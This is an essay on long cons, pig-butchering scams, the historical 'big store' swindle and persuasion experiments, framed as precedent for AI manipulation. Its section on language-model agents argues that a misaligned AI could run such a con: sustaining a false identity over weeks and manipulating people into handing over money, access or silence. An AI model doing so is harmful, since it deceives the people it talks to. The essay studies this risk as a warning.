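# Long cons, romance scams and social engineering as precedents for AI manipulation

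## What long frauds are and why they are read as a warning about AI

A confidence game, or con, is a fraud in which the victim hands over something of value because the fraudster has won their trust. A long con runs for days, months or years before the main loss. Romance scams and fake investment schemes are often long cons, and police, courts and researchers have extensively documented how they work. People who study artificial intelligence are interested in these records because fraudsters work mainly through conversation, and AI systems can converse.

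One well-documented case is that of Shan Hanes, who in late 2022 ran Heartland Tri-State, the local bank in Elkhart, Kansas, a farming town of about 2,000 people. The bank had about $139 million in assets. Hanes seemed an unlikely target. He was chairman of the Kansas Bankers Association at the time and often testified before Congress, according to *Victim or Perpetrator?* (Engen, 2025), a feature in the trade magazine *Bank Director*. In a 2022 interview, he had listed awareness of cryptocurrency as a top priority for his board. Then a stranger befriended him on WhatsApp and slowly talked him into investing in cryptocurrency. He started with small sums, and an app supplied by the scammer showed promising gains.

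Hanes could never withdraw those gains. Each payment led to a demand for another, to "unfreeze" the money he had already sent. He drained his own accounts, then took $60,000 from a daughter's college fund, $40,000 from his church and $10,000 from an investment club. He then began sending the bank's money, according to the *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024) by the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. Between 30 May and 7 July 2023 he sent ten wires totaling about $47.1 million to a cryptocurrency wallet in his own name, and from there to accounts that regulators believed scammers controlled. Six of the ten exceeded the bank's daily limit, but senior employees approved them anyway, and the bank borrowed heavily to cover the wires.

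On the morning of 5 July Hanes asked a neighbour and client, Brian Mitchell, to lend him $12 million for ten days, and showed him a balance of about $40 million on a phone. Mitchell recalled telling him, "You're in a scam, dude," according to NBC Miami's *Cryptocurrency 'pig butchering' scam wrecks Kansas bank, sends ex-CEO to prison*. He advised Hanes to fly to Hong Kong, where the money supposedly was, and collect a bank cheque. Later that day Hanes had the bank wire $8 million more, and two days later another $4.4 million.

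State regulators closed the bank on 28 July. Hanes pleaded guilty to embezzlement, and a federal judge sentenced him to 293 months in prison. The bank's investors lost $9 million, according to *Former CEO of failed bank sentenced to prison*, a statement from the inspector general of the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits. (The statement gives the number of wires as eleven, probably because it includes a first transfer of $5,000 in mid-May.) The Department of Justice says the FBI later recovered about $8 million.

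The payments and their order are well established, but what the messages said is much less clear. Prosecutors did not know who was writing to Hanes, he never testified, and the central bank's staff found his explanations unreliable. He was also not only a victim. Prosecutors blamed his greed and his lawyer blamed "an extremely well-run cryptocurrency scam", and they may both be right.

### Fraud, cons and social engineering

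Fraud means gaining money, property or some other advantage by deliberate deception. Many frauds need no relationship, as when an online seller takes payment and ships nothing. In a confidence game, the fraudster first gains the victim's trust, and the victim then pays willingly. Hanes's case was a long con because he began buying cryptocurrency in December 2022 and did not use the bank's money until the following May. Investigators call this variety a pig-butchering scam. The fraudster builds a friendship or romance online and then steers the victim to a fake investment platform. The name compares the victim to a pig fattened before slaughter.

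Social engineering is a computer security term for getting people to give access, information or money by deceiving them instead of breaking a technical barrier. The glossary entry for *social engineering* from NIST, the US government's standards agency, includes both a narrow and a wide definition. The narrow one is tricking someone into revealing information such as a password. The wide one also covers unauthorised access and fraud, and mentions associating with a person "to gain confidence and trust". Under the wide definition, nearly every con is social engineering, but social engineering need not be a long con. A caller who poses as a forgetful employee may need only ten minutes to talk a help desk into resetting a password.

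### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Rational persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh for themselves. Mitchell attempted it when he told Hanes to go to Hong Kong and ask for a cheque, a test Hanes could have run.

Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, as with the $40 million balance on the phone. A deceiver can do this without saying anything false. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents influence one another, counts technically true statements with deliberately misleading implications as a deception technique.

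Coercion changes the consequences of refusing. The same study defines it as threatening and penalizing a target who does not comply. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers one example, sextortion, in which a criminal obtains an intimate picture and threatens to publish it unless the victim sends more. The victim may fully understand the situation and still give in.

Manipulation is the hardest of the four to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has run out of good reasons. He might make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his advice. Philosophers disagree about what makes such tactics manipulative. Some say they bypass reason, others that they are a form of trickery, and others that they are a form of pressure. In one influential account, Daniel Susser,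 Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum treat manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. But nagging and guilt trips happen in plain sight, and people still call them manipulative. In another version of the view, the intention behind the influence is hidden, though the target may notice the influence itself.

That version fits long frauds well. Hanes presumably knew that his WhatsApp friend wanted him to invest, but he did not know why. In long-horizon manipulation, the kind most relevant to AI, someone likewise builds influence over a person across many conversations for an aim hidden from that person.

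Researchers who test AI systems have had to choose definitions of manipulation that they can measure, and their definitions differ. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or degrading a person's capacity to reason, and treats deception as a special case of it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) sorts influence strategies into 31 "aligned" and 11 "misaligned" ones, and the misaligned group includes false information, threats and "creating dependency" (making someone reliant on you so that they are easier to control). Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, says that distinguishing manipulation from persuasion, coercion and physical force is both important and difficult. It is also difficult in practice, because a long fraud can move gradually from friendly advice to lies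 to threats.

### Language model agents and misaligned AI

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, including replies in a conversation. A language model agent is a language model run by software that gives it memory, tools and the ability to act over many steps without a person directing each one. An agent might send messages, keep notes on the replies and resume the conversation a week later.

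A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. This differs from misuse. When a criminal has a language model write romantic messages, the aim is the criminal's, and the model may be doing just what its user wants. A misaligned AI would have a hidden aim of its own, but its messages could look identical to the person reading them.

### The scale of reported fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. For 2025, the FBI counted 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in reported losses, 26% more than the year before. There were 859,532 complaints in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Fraud accounted for 45% of the 2025 complaints and about 85% of the losses. Ransomware, in which attackers lock a computer system and demand payment, accounted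 for $32 million in losses, but that figure excludes lost business, and some victims reported no amount.

The table gives the FBI's figures for some of the main types of crime. The last column divides losses by complaints.

| Type of crime, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | about $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | about $123,000 |
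| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | about $44,700 |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | about $40,100 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | about $1,100 |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | about $20,700 |

In business email compromise, a forged or hijacked message from a boss, colleague or supplier causes an organisation to pay the wrong account. The FBI uses "phishing" for unsolicited messages and calls that pretend to come from a real company and ask for personal details or passwords. Phishing produces far more complaints than investment fraud but about a fortieth of the losses. This gap fits the idea that fraudsters can take much more from each victim if they build trust first, but does not prove it, because the investment category also includes quick swindles and many phishing complaints involve no loss.

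The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so it counts a fake romance that ends on a fake trading platform as either romance fraud or investment fraud. The $929 million for romance fraud therefore probably understates how much money fraudsters obtained through false affection. Cryptocurrency investment fraud, the category closest to the Heartland case, came to $7.2 billion. Both figures include only reports to one agency in one country, and many victims never complain.

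The 2025 edition was also the first with a section on artificial intelligence. The FBI labeled 22,364 complaints "AI related", with losses of $893 million, roughly 4% of the total. The label applies when the information in a complaint refers to AI, so the count can include cases in which AI played a small part, and it leaves out victims who never suspected that a machine wrote to them. The figure covers criminals who use AI as a tool and does not measure misaligned AI.

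### The argument from precedent

The argument that connects this record to misaligned AI has five premises, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others.

1. Conversation alone can bring ordinary people to costly acts. The fraudster uses no force and breaks no lock, and may never meet the victim. Props such as a fake trading app can help, but it is talk that gets the victim to trust them. The word "ordinary" matters here, because the premise would be much weaker if it held only for unusually gullible people.

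2. The method is a teachable routine and needs no rare talent. Prosecutors saw in Hanes's transfers "a common pattern" in pig-butchering schemes: a first investment, then a payment to secure it, then another to release the earlier ones. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. If people whom a gang has forced into the work can run the fraud, the premise holds, then its power lies in the routine more than in the person who carries it out.

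3. Machines can carry out the routine. A language model agent would have to open a conversation, keep up an invented identity for weeks, remember what the target had confided, and choose a moment to ask for something. It would also have to be willing to do all this, since developers train models to refuse requests to deceive people.

4. Machine cost lets the routine reach far more people, or chosen people. A human fraudster has only so many hours, and each of them goes to one target at the expense of another. If an hour of conversation costs very little, an operator could hold millions of conversations at once. Alternatively, it could spend months on one person because of the position that person holds. Hanes was worth $47.1 million to his deceivers because he could move a bank's money as well as his own.

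5. What works for money also works for other things that a misaligned AI might want, such as access, errands or silence. Official definitions of fraud already reach beyond cash. The FBI's definition of confidence and romance fraud includes victims who launder money or goods for the fraudster, and the wide definition in NIST's glossary includes unauthorised access. Silence would mean that a person who had noticed something wrong told nobody.

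The conclusion is that a misaligned AI that can act only through conversation could still get people to do serious and harmful things on its behalf.

The premises require different kinds of evidence. The first two are about people and how fraud works, so court files, victim surveys and accounts from former scammers bear directly on them. The third and fourth are about machines, and only experiments with language models and figures on their cost can settle them. These four are enough to support a warning about criminals using AI. The fifth extends the argument from theft to the aims of a misaligned system, and the precedents for it are thinner because most fraudsters want money. The argument also assumes that an AI with hidden aims might exist, and the history of fraud provides no evidence about that.

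## The big-store con: a staged business built around one victim

By the early twentieth century, American con men had turned their trade into a routine with named stages. Maurer (1940), a linguist at the University of Louisville, recorded the stages in *The Big Con* after long conversations with the men who used them. In the most profitable games, the gang swindled its victim inside a "big store", a fake betting shop or brokerage where accomplices played all the clerks and customers.

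Maurer traced the big store to Ben Marks, a card sharp who worked the streets of Cheyenne, Wyoming, after the railway arrived in 1867. Marks opened a shop with attractive goods in the window, all priced at a dollar. Inside, his accomplices drew customers into rigged card games instead of selling them the goods. Stores like this could take only what a victim had on him, between $25 and $200. Later gangs learned to send the victim home for more money, and Maurer gives $75,000 as an example of what a store could then take.

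Three games used the big store. In the wire, the victim thought he was betting on races whose results a telegraph operator had held back. In the pay-off he thought the races were fixed, and in the rag he thought he had inside information about shares. The rag is the best one to follow because there is a good account of it that does not depend on Maurer. Len Reamey, an insider in Lou Blonger's Denver gang, described it to Van Cise, the district attorney who prosecuted the gang, and Van Cise (1936) published the description in *Fighting the Underworld*. *Anatomy Of A Con*, on a website about the gang, retells it step by step.

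### The rag, stage by stage

Two con men did most of the work. The roper found the victim and stayed with him, pretending to be a fellow investor, while the insideman posed as a trader with secret information. The stages below are Maurer's, with the con men's names for them in brackets. The details come from Denver.

1. Finding the victim ("putting the mark up"). Ropers watched hotels, stations and museums for well-dressed men buying out-of-town newspapers. A roper would ask such a man about a local street, and then whether he knew anyone in town. If he did not, the roper said that he was a tourist too. Tourists often ask each other for directions, so the victim had no reason to doubt it.

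2. Winning his confidence ("playing the con for him"). The two men went sightseeing, and the roper asked about the victim's work. The victim believed he had found some company, and the roper had asked him for nothing else.

3. Meeting the insideman ("roping the mark"). On their walk they came across a pocketbook, which the insideman had just dropped. It held a bond in his name from a large eastern firm and a newspaper clipping about a stranger's huge winnings on a stock exchange. When the owner came looking for it, the victim believed that chance had introduced him to a rich and trusted trader. He had read the papers before he met the man, so they did not look like part of a sales pitch.

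4. Explaining the scheme ("telling the tale"). The insideman reluctantly admitted that the clipping was about him. He said that his company sent him coded telegrams with instructions to trade, and that he was not allowed to trade for himself. If the other two placed trades with his money, they could keep a quarter of the winnings. The victim believed him because the story explained why a rich man needed strangers, and because nobody seemed to want the victim's own money.

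5. Letting him win ("the convincer"). A convincer is a small real gain that the fraudsters let the victim make, so that a larger stake looks safe. The Denver store was a suite of rooms with a desk, a dead telephone and a blackboard made of oilcloth, which was easy to carry away. The insideman gave the roper and the victim $500 each to bet that General Motors shares would rise. A few minutes later the victim went to look at the board, saw that the price had gone up, and collected $1,000. He now believed in the tips because he had seen one pay. The win cost the gang nothing, since the money went straight back to the insideman for the next trade.

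6. Measuring his wealth ("the breakdown"). While the victim was looking at the board, the other two agreed on how much to take from him, perhaps $20,000. They relied on what he had told the roper while sightseeing. The victim had taken those questions for small talk, and so far he had handled only other people's money.

7. Sending him home for money ("the send"). The next trade seemed to make a profit of $40,000. The clerk counted about $62,000 into the victim's hands, in bundles with real notes only on the outside. Then the roper made a deliberate blunder. He asked for the return of two credit orders, papers in which he and the victim had each promised to cover $20,000 if the trade failed. The clerk asked whether they had accounts in Denver, and took back the cash until they could prove that they were good for the money. The insideman offered to lend them the proof, but the next morning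 he produced a telegram saying that his uncle, who was to send it, was away. So the victim took a train home for $20,000. He believed that he had already won and had only to show his money, not risk it. The clerk's demand also seemed fair, since a person who trades on credit ought to be able to pay.

8. Taking the money ("the touch"). When the victim returned, a mix-up over initials meant that he had to bring his money to the store in cash. He left it there while the three men went out for a cold drink, and the gang swapped it for a dummy package. The men then made more trades against their winnings, and the roper bought a share that the insideman had told him to sell. The price fell ten points, and everything was apparently gone. The victim believed that a fool had ruined them all. The roper had blundered before, and he seemed to have lost just as much.

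9. Getting rid of him ("the blow-off"). The insideman attacked the roper, the clerk threatened to call the police, and all three men hurried out. The insideman then put the victim on a train to San Francisco, where he promised to win the money back. Telegrams sent the victim on to Chicago, then New York, then home. Each one gave him some reason to think that his friend was still trying to help.

10. Dealing with the law ("the fix"). If the victim went back to Denver to complain, policemen in the gang's pay escorted him around town and did their best to confuse him. He naturally took them for policemen doing their job. The gang left Denver's own residents alone, because angry voters would have made trouble for the officials it bribed. Van Cise trusted the police so little that he raised private money to hire investigators from out of town, according to Denver Public Library's *Photo Archive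 Friday*. He eventually convicted 20 men, including Blonger.

### Why the victim's checks failed

This victim read documents, looked at the prices himself, held the cash and listened to another investor, so he was not especially careless. People usually have good reason to believe several sources that agree, because independent sources seldom make the same mistake. In the big store, one gang controlled all the sources, so agreement among ten people was no better evidence than one person's word. The fake trading app on Shan Hanes's phone served the same purpose as the oilcloth blackboard.

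Even a real bank could be part of the con. In the early 1900s, a gang led by Robert Boatright ran fake foot races in Webb City, Missouri. Victims often asked the cashier of a local bank whether Boatright was reliable, and he always said yes. A man named Wright sued over the loss of $5,100, and in *Stewart v. Wright* a federal appeals judge, Hook (1906), concluded that the cashier knew what would happen to the victims. Hook thought the scheme would have lost most of its power if the bank's officers had told the truth and refused to handle the money.

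The wire shows another way for a check to fail. After a first bet had paid off, the victim could confirm in a genuine afternoon newspaper that the horse had won, according to the companion page on the wire in *Anatomy Of A Con*, which draws on a 1912 *Washington Post* article. But the race result didn't show whether the betting shop was real, which was what the victim needed to know.

The riskiest moment for the gang was probably the send. The victim spent days among bankers and relatives outside the con, any of whom might have warned him, as Brian Mitchell warned Hanes. The gang could only ask him to keep quiet, and they gave him a respectable reason: gossip could get the insideman into trouble. J. Frank Norfleet, a Texas rancher whom a similar gang caught in 1919, borrowed $20,000 from his banker at this stage. When he returned with it, the gang played much the same trick again, this time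 with $160,000 of imaginary winnings, according to the Hays Free Press, a Texas newspaper.

### Cooling the mark out

Some victims were still angry enough to go to the police or chase the gang, so con men sometimes added another stage. The sociologist Erving Goffman began his essay *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952) with this stage, in which an accomplice called the "cooler" stays behind and consoles the victim until he is ready to go home quietly.

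Goffman thought the victim's anger was about more than money. By joining the scheme, the victim has committed himself to the idea that he is shrewd, and has dropped the excuses that used to protect him from failure. Then he finds out he was easy to fool. The cooler has to give him a new way of seeing himself that he can live with.

The cooler can let the victim shout until he calms down. He can also act as a friend, and Goffman says one reason to befriend the victim beforehand is that a friend has an excuse to stay. In "stalling", the cooler lets the victim believe there is still a slight chance that the money is not lost, which gives him time to get used to the loss. The telegrams from city to city would have had this effect. The two may also reach an unspoken bargain in which the victim makes no fuss and nobody else finds out.

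In the wire, the con men made the loss look like a misunderstanding. The telegraph operator told the victim to "place" his money on a certain horse, and the horse came second. The operator then explained that "place" was the betting term for second, and that the victim should never have bet on the horse to win. Some victims came back to try again the same day.

Others refused to be consoled, and some people who cannot accept a loss keep paying. Norfleet instead chased the gang for 30,000 miles, according to the subtitle of his memoir. Goffman's essay helps explain why victims stay silent, but it is weak evidence about how often cooling works. It reports no interviews with victims, most of its examples come from ordinary life (restaurant complaints, lost jobs, rejected proposals), and its criminal terms come mainly from Maurer.

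### "You can't cheat an honest man"

Maurer called this old saying trite but wise, and wrote that con men prosper only because their victims are dishonest. There is some truth in this. In all three big-store games, the victim thinks he has an unfair advantage over somebody else, which makes him reluctant to complain.

In New York, the victim's own illegal purpose could even protect the con man from prison. A man named Felix lost $50,000 to the wire, but in *People v. Tompkins* (1906) the New York Court of Appeals held that a larceny conviction could not stand, because Felix had handed over his money for an illegal purpose. The judges did not much like this rule, which by then survived only in New York and Wisconsin, and they urged the legislature to change it.

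Hook reached the opposite result in Wright's case. Wright expected to take part in a swindle, but Hook pointed out that the gang had sought him out and awakened a desire for wrongful gain that "might otherwise have remained dormant". The gang had also planned for its victims to incriminate themselves so that they could not go to court.

Wright knew that the race was supposed to be fixed, so his case does not disprove the saying. Other victims of the same gang are better tests. The gang told some of them that a talented runner had been treated unfairly, and asked them to back him in a race against a man he could easily beat, which is not cheating. The trial court's earlier ruling, *Wright v. Stewart*, describes farmers who went to Webb City with a bank letter of credit to buy cheap cattle and heard about the foot races only when they arrived. But Hook added that the gang always played on greed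 as well.

The saying fits Norfleet less well. In a Dallas hotel, he found a pocketbook in his chair containing $240 in cash and a $100,000 bond, according to Fort Worth Magazine's *Sweet Revenge J. Frank Norfleet*. His memoir, *Norfleet*, says that finding the owner was his idea. According to Strong's *Payback Time*, he then turned down a $100 reward, and the supposed owner offered to invest the money for him instead. The next day the $100 had apparently become $800, and Norfleet agreed to put that into further trades. The trick depended on his returning the pocketbook, so an honest man suited the gang better than a thief.

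Amy Reading, who wrote a book about Norfleet, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *A victim turns the tables on con men* that the swindler begins by asking for a friendly or charitable gesture. The hints that something might be illegal come later, and gradually. The saying is therefore wrong about who can be drawn in, but partly right about the position many victims were in by the end. It was also convenient for the people who repeated it. Goffman observed that con men protect themselves from remorse by thinking of the victim as a fool with criminal leanings.

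### How far Maurer can be trusted

Maurer's informants had reasons to make themselves look clever and their victims look guilty. He also admitted moving some episodes from one con man to another and changing names and circumstances, partly to protect people. Nobody can now check most of what he heard, because he destroyed nearly all his interview transcripts in the months before his death in 1981, according to CrimeReads' *David Maurer the Dean of Criminal Language*. Con men and police agreed with his estimate that roughly 90% of victims never came forward, but neither group could count those victims.

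His account of the method is better supported. He wrote that at Boatright's fake prize fights an accomplice slipped the victim money to bet with. Thirty-four years earlier, Hook had described much the same trick at the foot races, though there Boatright passed the money himself. Reamey's account of the rag also closely matches Maurer's stages. In 1915 workmen clearing abandoned rooms in Denver found a fake betting parlour with hidden wiring, torn-up betting tickets and the chalk marks of a blackboard, according to a *Rocky Mountain News* report that *Anatomy Of A Con* reprints.

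Maurer wrote that con men never use violence to separate a victim from his money, but the court records show that Boatright's men drew revolvers on victims who made trouble. Even this con, famous for its talk, did not always rely on talk alone. Maurer also had no way of counting the people who turned the roper down, so his book cannot show what share of travellers would have fallen for the game.

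## Authority, urgency, scarcity and reciprocity: what the experiments show

Unlike Maurer, psychologists can count refusals, because they can put the same request to two groups of people and change one feature of it for one group. A lever is a feature that makes more people agree, whatever the merits of the request.

The best-known list of persuasion techniques comes from *Influence* (1984) by the American psychologist Robert Cialdini, who studied how salespeople and fundraisers get people to say yes. He listed six and later added a seventh, unity, meaning a sense of shared identity. The Denver gang used all of the original six in its fake stock exchange.

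| Lever | Why the person agrees | In the Denver rag |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The person asking seems entitled to ask, or seems to know best | The clerk demands proof of funds |
| Scarcity | There seems to be little of the thing to go round | Only the insideman's few friends can use his tips |
| Reciprocity | The other person has already given something, or given way | The insideman stakes the victim with his own money |
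| Commitment and consistency | The person has already taken a step in the same direction | Small trades come before large ones |
| Liking | The other person seems friendly or similar | The roper is a fellow tourist |
| Social proof | Other people seem to be doing the same | The roper invests too |

Urgency, which is not on the list, is easy to confuse with scarcity. Urgency means having little time to decide, while scarcity means limited supply. A caller who says that thieves are emptying your bank account creates urgency, though nothing is scarce. A limited-edition print may be scarce for years without any deadline. Fraudsters often combine the two. One victim interviewed for the Office of Fair Trading's *The psychology of scams* (2009) recalled callers who said the deadline had passed, but they would be nice and allow a little longer because they had not sold their whole allocation. The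 callers used the deadline to create urgency and the allocation to suggest scarcity, and they presented the extension as a favour, which invited one in return.

Authority differs from coercion because people accept its right to give orders, though a fake police officer can use both. Commitment differs from a sunk cost, which is money or effort already spent. Someone who has answered a few questions for free may feel committed without having lost anything.

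### Seven principles from staged street scams

Stajano and Wilson (2009), in *Understanding scam victims*, drew up a different list. Frank Stajano is a computer scientist at Cambridge, and Paul Wilson co-presented *The Real Hustle*, a BBC series that played real scams on members of the public in front of hidden cameras. The presenters then explained the trick and returned the money. The two men's seven principles are:

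- Distraction: people miss what is happening while something else holds their interest.
- Social compliance: people have learned not to question authority.
- Herd: suspicious people relax when everyone around them seems to take the same risk.
- Dishonesty: a victim who has done something illegal finds it harder to seek help.
- Deception: things and people are not what they seem.
- Need and greed: a fraudster who knows what people want can steer them.
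- Time: people under time pressure reason less.

In one scam, Wilson posed as a policeman and ordered a man who was buying a car to stay in his chair. Wilson then drove off in the car, and the man sat there for more than 20 minutes. In another, a driver in Las Vegas refused to let Wilson park his car because he had been robbed by a fake valet before. Wilson complimented the car, let the driver park it by the door himself, and asked only for the keys, which the driver handed over.

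Three of Cialdini's levers (authority, social proof and scarcity) closely match principles on this list, which is some evidence that both lists describe something real. Stajano and Wilson thought they were the first to point out the dishonesty principle, but Judge Hook had described the same tactic in 1906.

The programme can't show how often the scams work. Stajano and Wilson say it was not a controlled experiment, and television favours scams that succeed. When the team set up a fake recruitment agency, one woman who worked with fraud victims refused to fill in anything that could compromise her. The producer cut her from the programme, although Wilson objected.

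### Authority in the laboratory and the hospital

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, paid 40 men $4.50 each to come to Yale University for what they believed was a study of memory. A stern experimenter in a grey technician's coat told each man to give what seemed to be another volunteer, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the shock by 15 volts each time. The learner, an accomplice in the next room, received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he made no further sound. If a man hesitated, the experimenter had four replies, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on."

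Twenty-six of the 40 participants continued to 450 volts, and many of them sweated, trembled or stuttered. Fourteen psychology students who read a description of the experiment had predicted that about 1% of people would go that far. The result is useful evidence that ordinary people can be talked into harmful acts. The gap between it and the students' prediction is also a reason to be wary of the usual reaction to fraud victims, "I would never fall for that".

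Obedience varied across versions of the experiment, so 65% is not a general rate. It fell to 40% when participants sat in the same room as the learner, according to Scientific American. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 variants with 740 participants and found that 43.6% went to the end. The rate depended on, among other things, how legitimate the experimenter seemed, how far away he was, and whether other people pressed the participant to disobey. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), a critique of how psychologists tell this story, accepts that situations influence people. But it argues, drawing on archival research, that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high obedience and then presented the result as a discovery about human nature.

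Milgram's result has held up reasonably well. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Burger repeated a version in which the learner first protests aloud at 150 volts, and stopped each of his 70 participants at that point to spare them distress. According to the British Psychological Society, 70% were willing to go on, compared with 82.5% in the 1960s. Of Milgram's participants who passed 150 volts, 79% continued to the end, at 450 volts. If the same share of those willing to go on in Burger's study had done so, about 55% of all his participants would have reached 450 volts.

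Fraudsters are rarely in the same room as their victims, and distance weakened obedience in Milgram's experiments. When his experimenter gave orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants obeyed fully. But in a study by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues (1966), most nurses followed a telephone order. A stranger who called himself a doctor rang 22 nurses on hospital wards and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules forbade orders by telephone. Twenty-one set out to give the drug, a harmless placebo, before an observer stopped them. In a later study by Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson (1977), the drug was familiar and nurses could talk to colleagues, and 16 of 18 did not give the overdose. Together, the two studies suggest that authority is strongest when the person cannot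 easily check the order.

Another problem with applying Milgram to fraud is that psychologists usually define obedience more narrowly than doing as one is told. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* defines it as deciding to comply with a legitimate authority's demand despite seeing the demand as immoral and feeling conflicted about it. The men in Milgram's experiments fit this definition, but many fraud victims do not. Someone who moves savings to a "safe account" on the orders of a fake bank official sees nothing immoral in it and may feel relieved.

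People also have good reasons to trust some authorities. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021) reported that only 27 of about 800 volunteers had disobeyed an experimenter's orders, which included giving another person real shocks. Volunteers presumably assume that a university would not let anything terrible happen, and they are usually right.

### Small requests, favours, scarce goods and deadlines

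Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) ran the founding experiments on commitment. They telephoned housewives in California and asked a few questions about soap. Three days later, they asked the same women to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to list every household product. About 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who heard only the large request. In a second experiment, 76% of householders who had accepted a small sign about safe driving agreed two weeks later to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front garden, compared with 17% of those who had received no earlier request.

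This is the foot-in-the-door effect, though 76% is far from typical. Arthur Beaman and colleagues (1983) pooled later experiments and found a small average effect, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or the opposite one. Gradual escalation may still matter a great deal when there are many steps. Milgram's participants approached 450 volts in 15-volt steps, so each decision was only whether to add 15 more. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) notes that some psychologists explain their behaviour partly by the tendency to continue what one has started.

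In a study of reciprocity, Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon, and 17% agreed. Other students first heard a much larger request, to counsel young offenders every week for two years. They all refused, but half then agreed to the zoo trip. The researchers argued that people feel they should answer a concession with one of their own. Oliver Genschow and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment and found the effect again.

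The evidence on scarcity is less direct, because the studies measured how much people wanted a product, not whether they would send money to a stranger. The Office of Fair Trading report describes an experiment in which people found cookies most desirable when heavy demand had made them scarce, and another in which scarcity made art prints and wine more attractive. A third study found a link between scarcity and preference only for popular goods whose supply was actually limited. On urgency, Stajano and Wilson cite work by Melissa Finucane and colleagues (2000), who showed that time pressure can shift people from reasoning to relying on their feelings.

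Emma Williams, Joanne Hinds and Adam Joinson (2018) made a rare comparison of authority and urgency in the field. They rated nine simulated phishing emails, which an organisation had sent to 62,000 of its employees, for signs of each. Employees were more likely to click when the email appealed to authority. But this result is less firm than the number of employees makes it look, because there were only nine emails and they differed in many other ways.

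### Testing the levers on scams

The most direct test is in the report that the psychologists Stephen Lea, Peter Fischer and Kath Evans of the University of Exeter wrote for the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's consumer regulator. They analysed interviews with 25 victims and counted words in 583 scam letters, emails and web pages. Words to do with trust and official standing appeared in 97% of these texts, as did words suggesting scarcity. Words inviting a small first step, such as a phone call, appeared in 98%.

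These figures show little about persuasion. Any letter written to get a reply has to explain how to reply, and the researchers warned against reading too much into such words. They also did not count the same words in honest advertising, where the counts might have been just as high.

The team then surveyed the public and received 219 usable questionnaires. Victims and near-victims reported being more open than other respondents to nearly every kind of influence. Openness to the techniques scammers use most did not distinguish them from other respondents any better than openness to the other techniques did. But people were recalling scams after they knew the outcome, which may have affected their answers.

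The last study was an experiment in which researchers posted 10,000 imitation prize letters. The eight versions varied in whether the letter looked official, whether it tried to stir up emotion, and whether the prize was large or moderate. In half of the envelopes, people saw the imitation scam first and found out that it was research only if they opened it. Recipients were asked to return a questionnaire rather than send money, and 947 did.

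The plainest version of the letter, with a moderate prize, no official markings and no emotional appeal, drew the most replies (148). The others drew between 109 and 128, and the differences were too small to rule out chance. Among people who saw the scam first, the stated intention to respond was highest when the letter had both official markings and an emotional appeal, or neither. These results don't fit a simple theory in which each added lever increases the response. Returning a free questionnaire is very different from posting a cheque, which weakens the experiment, but it is the only one here that varied the levers in something close to a real scam.

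### Narrowed attention, or sound reasoning from false facts

One theory is that scams work through "visceral" influences, strong states such as greed, fear, pain or sexual desire. In this theory, the promise of a cure or a fortune takes up so much of a person's attention that they overlook signs of fraud. Jeff Langenderfer and Terence Shimp (2001) developed the theory from a survey of expert opinion and called it tentative. Some victims describe themselves this way. "If I'd taken time, I would've thought myself out of it," one told the Office of Fair Trading interviewers.

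The rival account is that victims reason much as everyone does, but from false information. Another victim said that the "real clincher" was an invitation to look for himself. He went to the website and it matched what the callers had told him. Victims in the survey also reported putting more mental effort into the scam than non-victims did, which counts against the idea that they barely thought. The researchers attribute this difference to most non-victims throwing such letters away almost unread. That is plausible, but it means that people who escape may do so by refusing to engage, rather than by reasoning better.

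Some victims knew they were gambling. One sent £12 in the hope of about £5,800, though he said he knew it was "not going to happen". At those stakes, a chance of about one in 480 that the prize was real would have made the bet fair, but the true chance was zero.

The two accounts imply different remedies. If strong feeling narrows attention, a few days' delay should help even if the victim learns nothing new. If the problem is false information, an independent check should help a lot and delay alone only a little. The Heartland case fits neither account perfectly, because Shan Hanes had months to calm down and still ignored Brian Mitchell's independent advice. Each account probably applies to different victims, or to the same victim at different times.

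### One contact or many weeks

Urgency works best in a single contact, because people soon stop believing deadlines that keep passing without consequence. Scarcity also weakens with repetition, because people find a deal less attractive if they expect a similar one soon. Authority can also work immediately, because people give someone with a uniform or job title the trust that real officials have earned, though fraudsters posing as police sometimes keep up the act for days.

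A fraudster can build more liking, reciprocity and commitment with each friendly conversation, favour or small payment. A slow approach also lets victims reach the desired conclusion themselves, and in Wilson's experience people accept their own ideas more readily than other people's. Long cons therefore often save urgency for the end. Stajano and Wilson describe a build-up of days, weeks or months, after which the victim must pay at once or lose everything.

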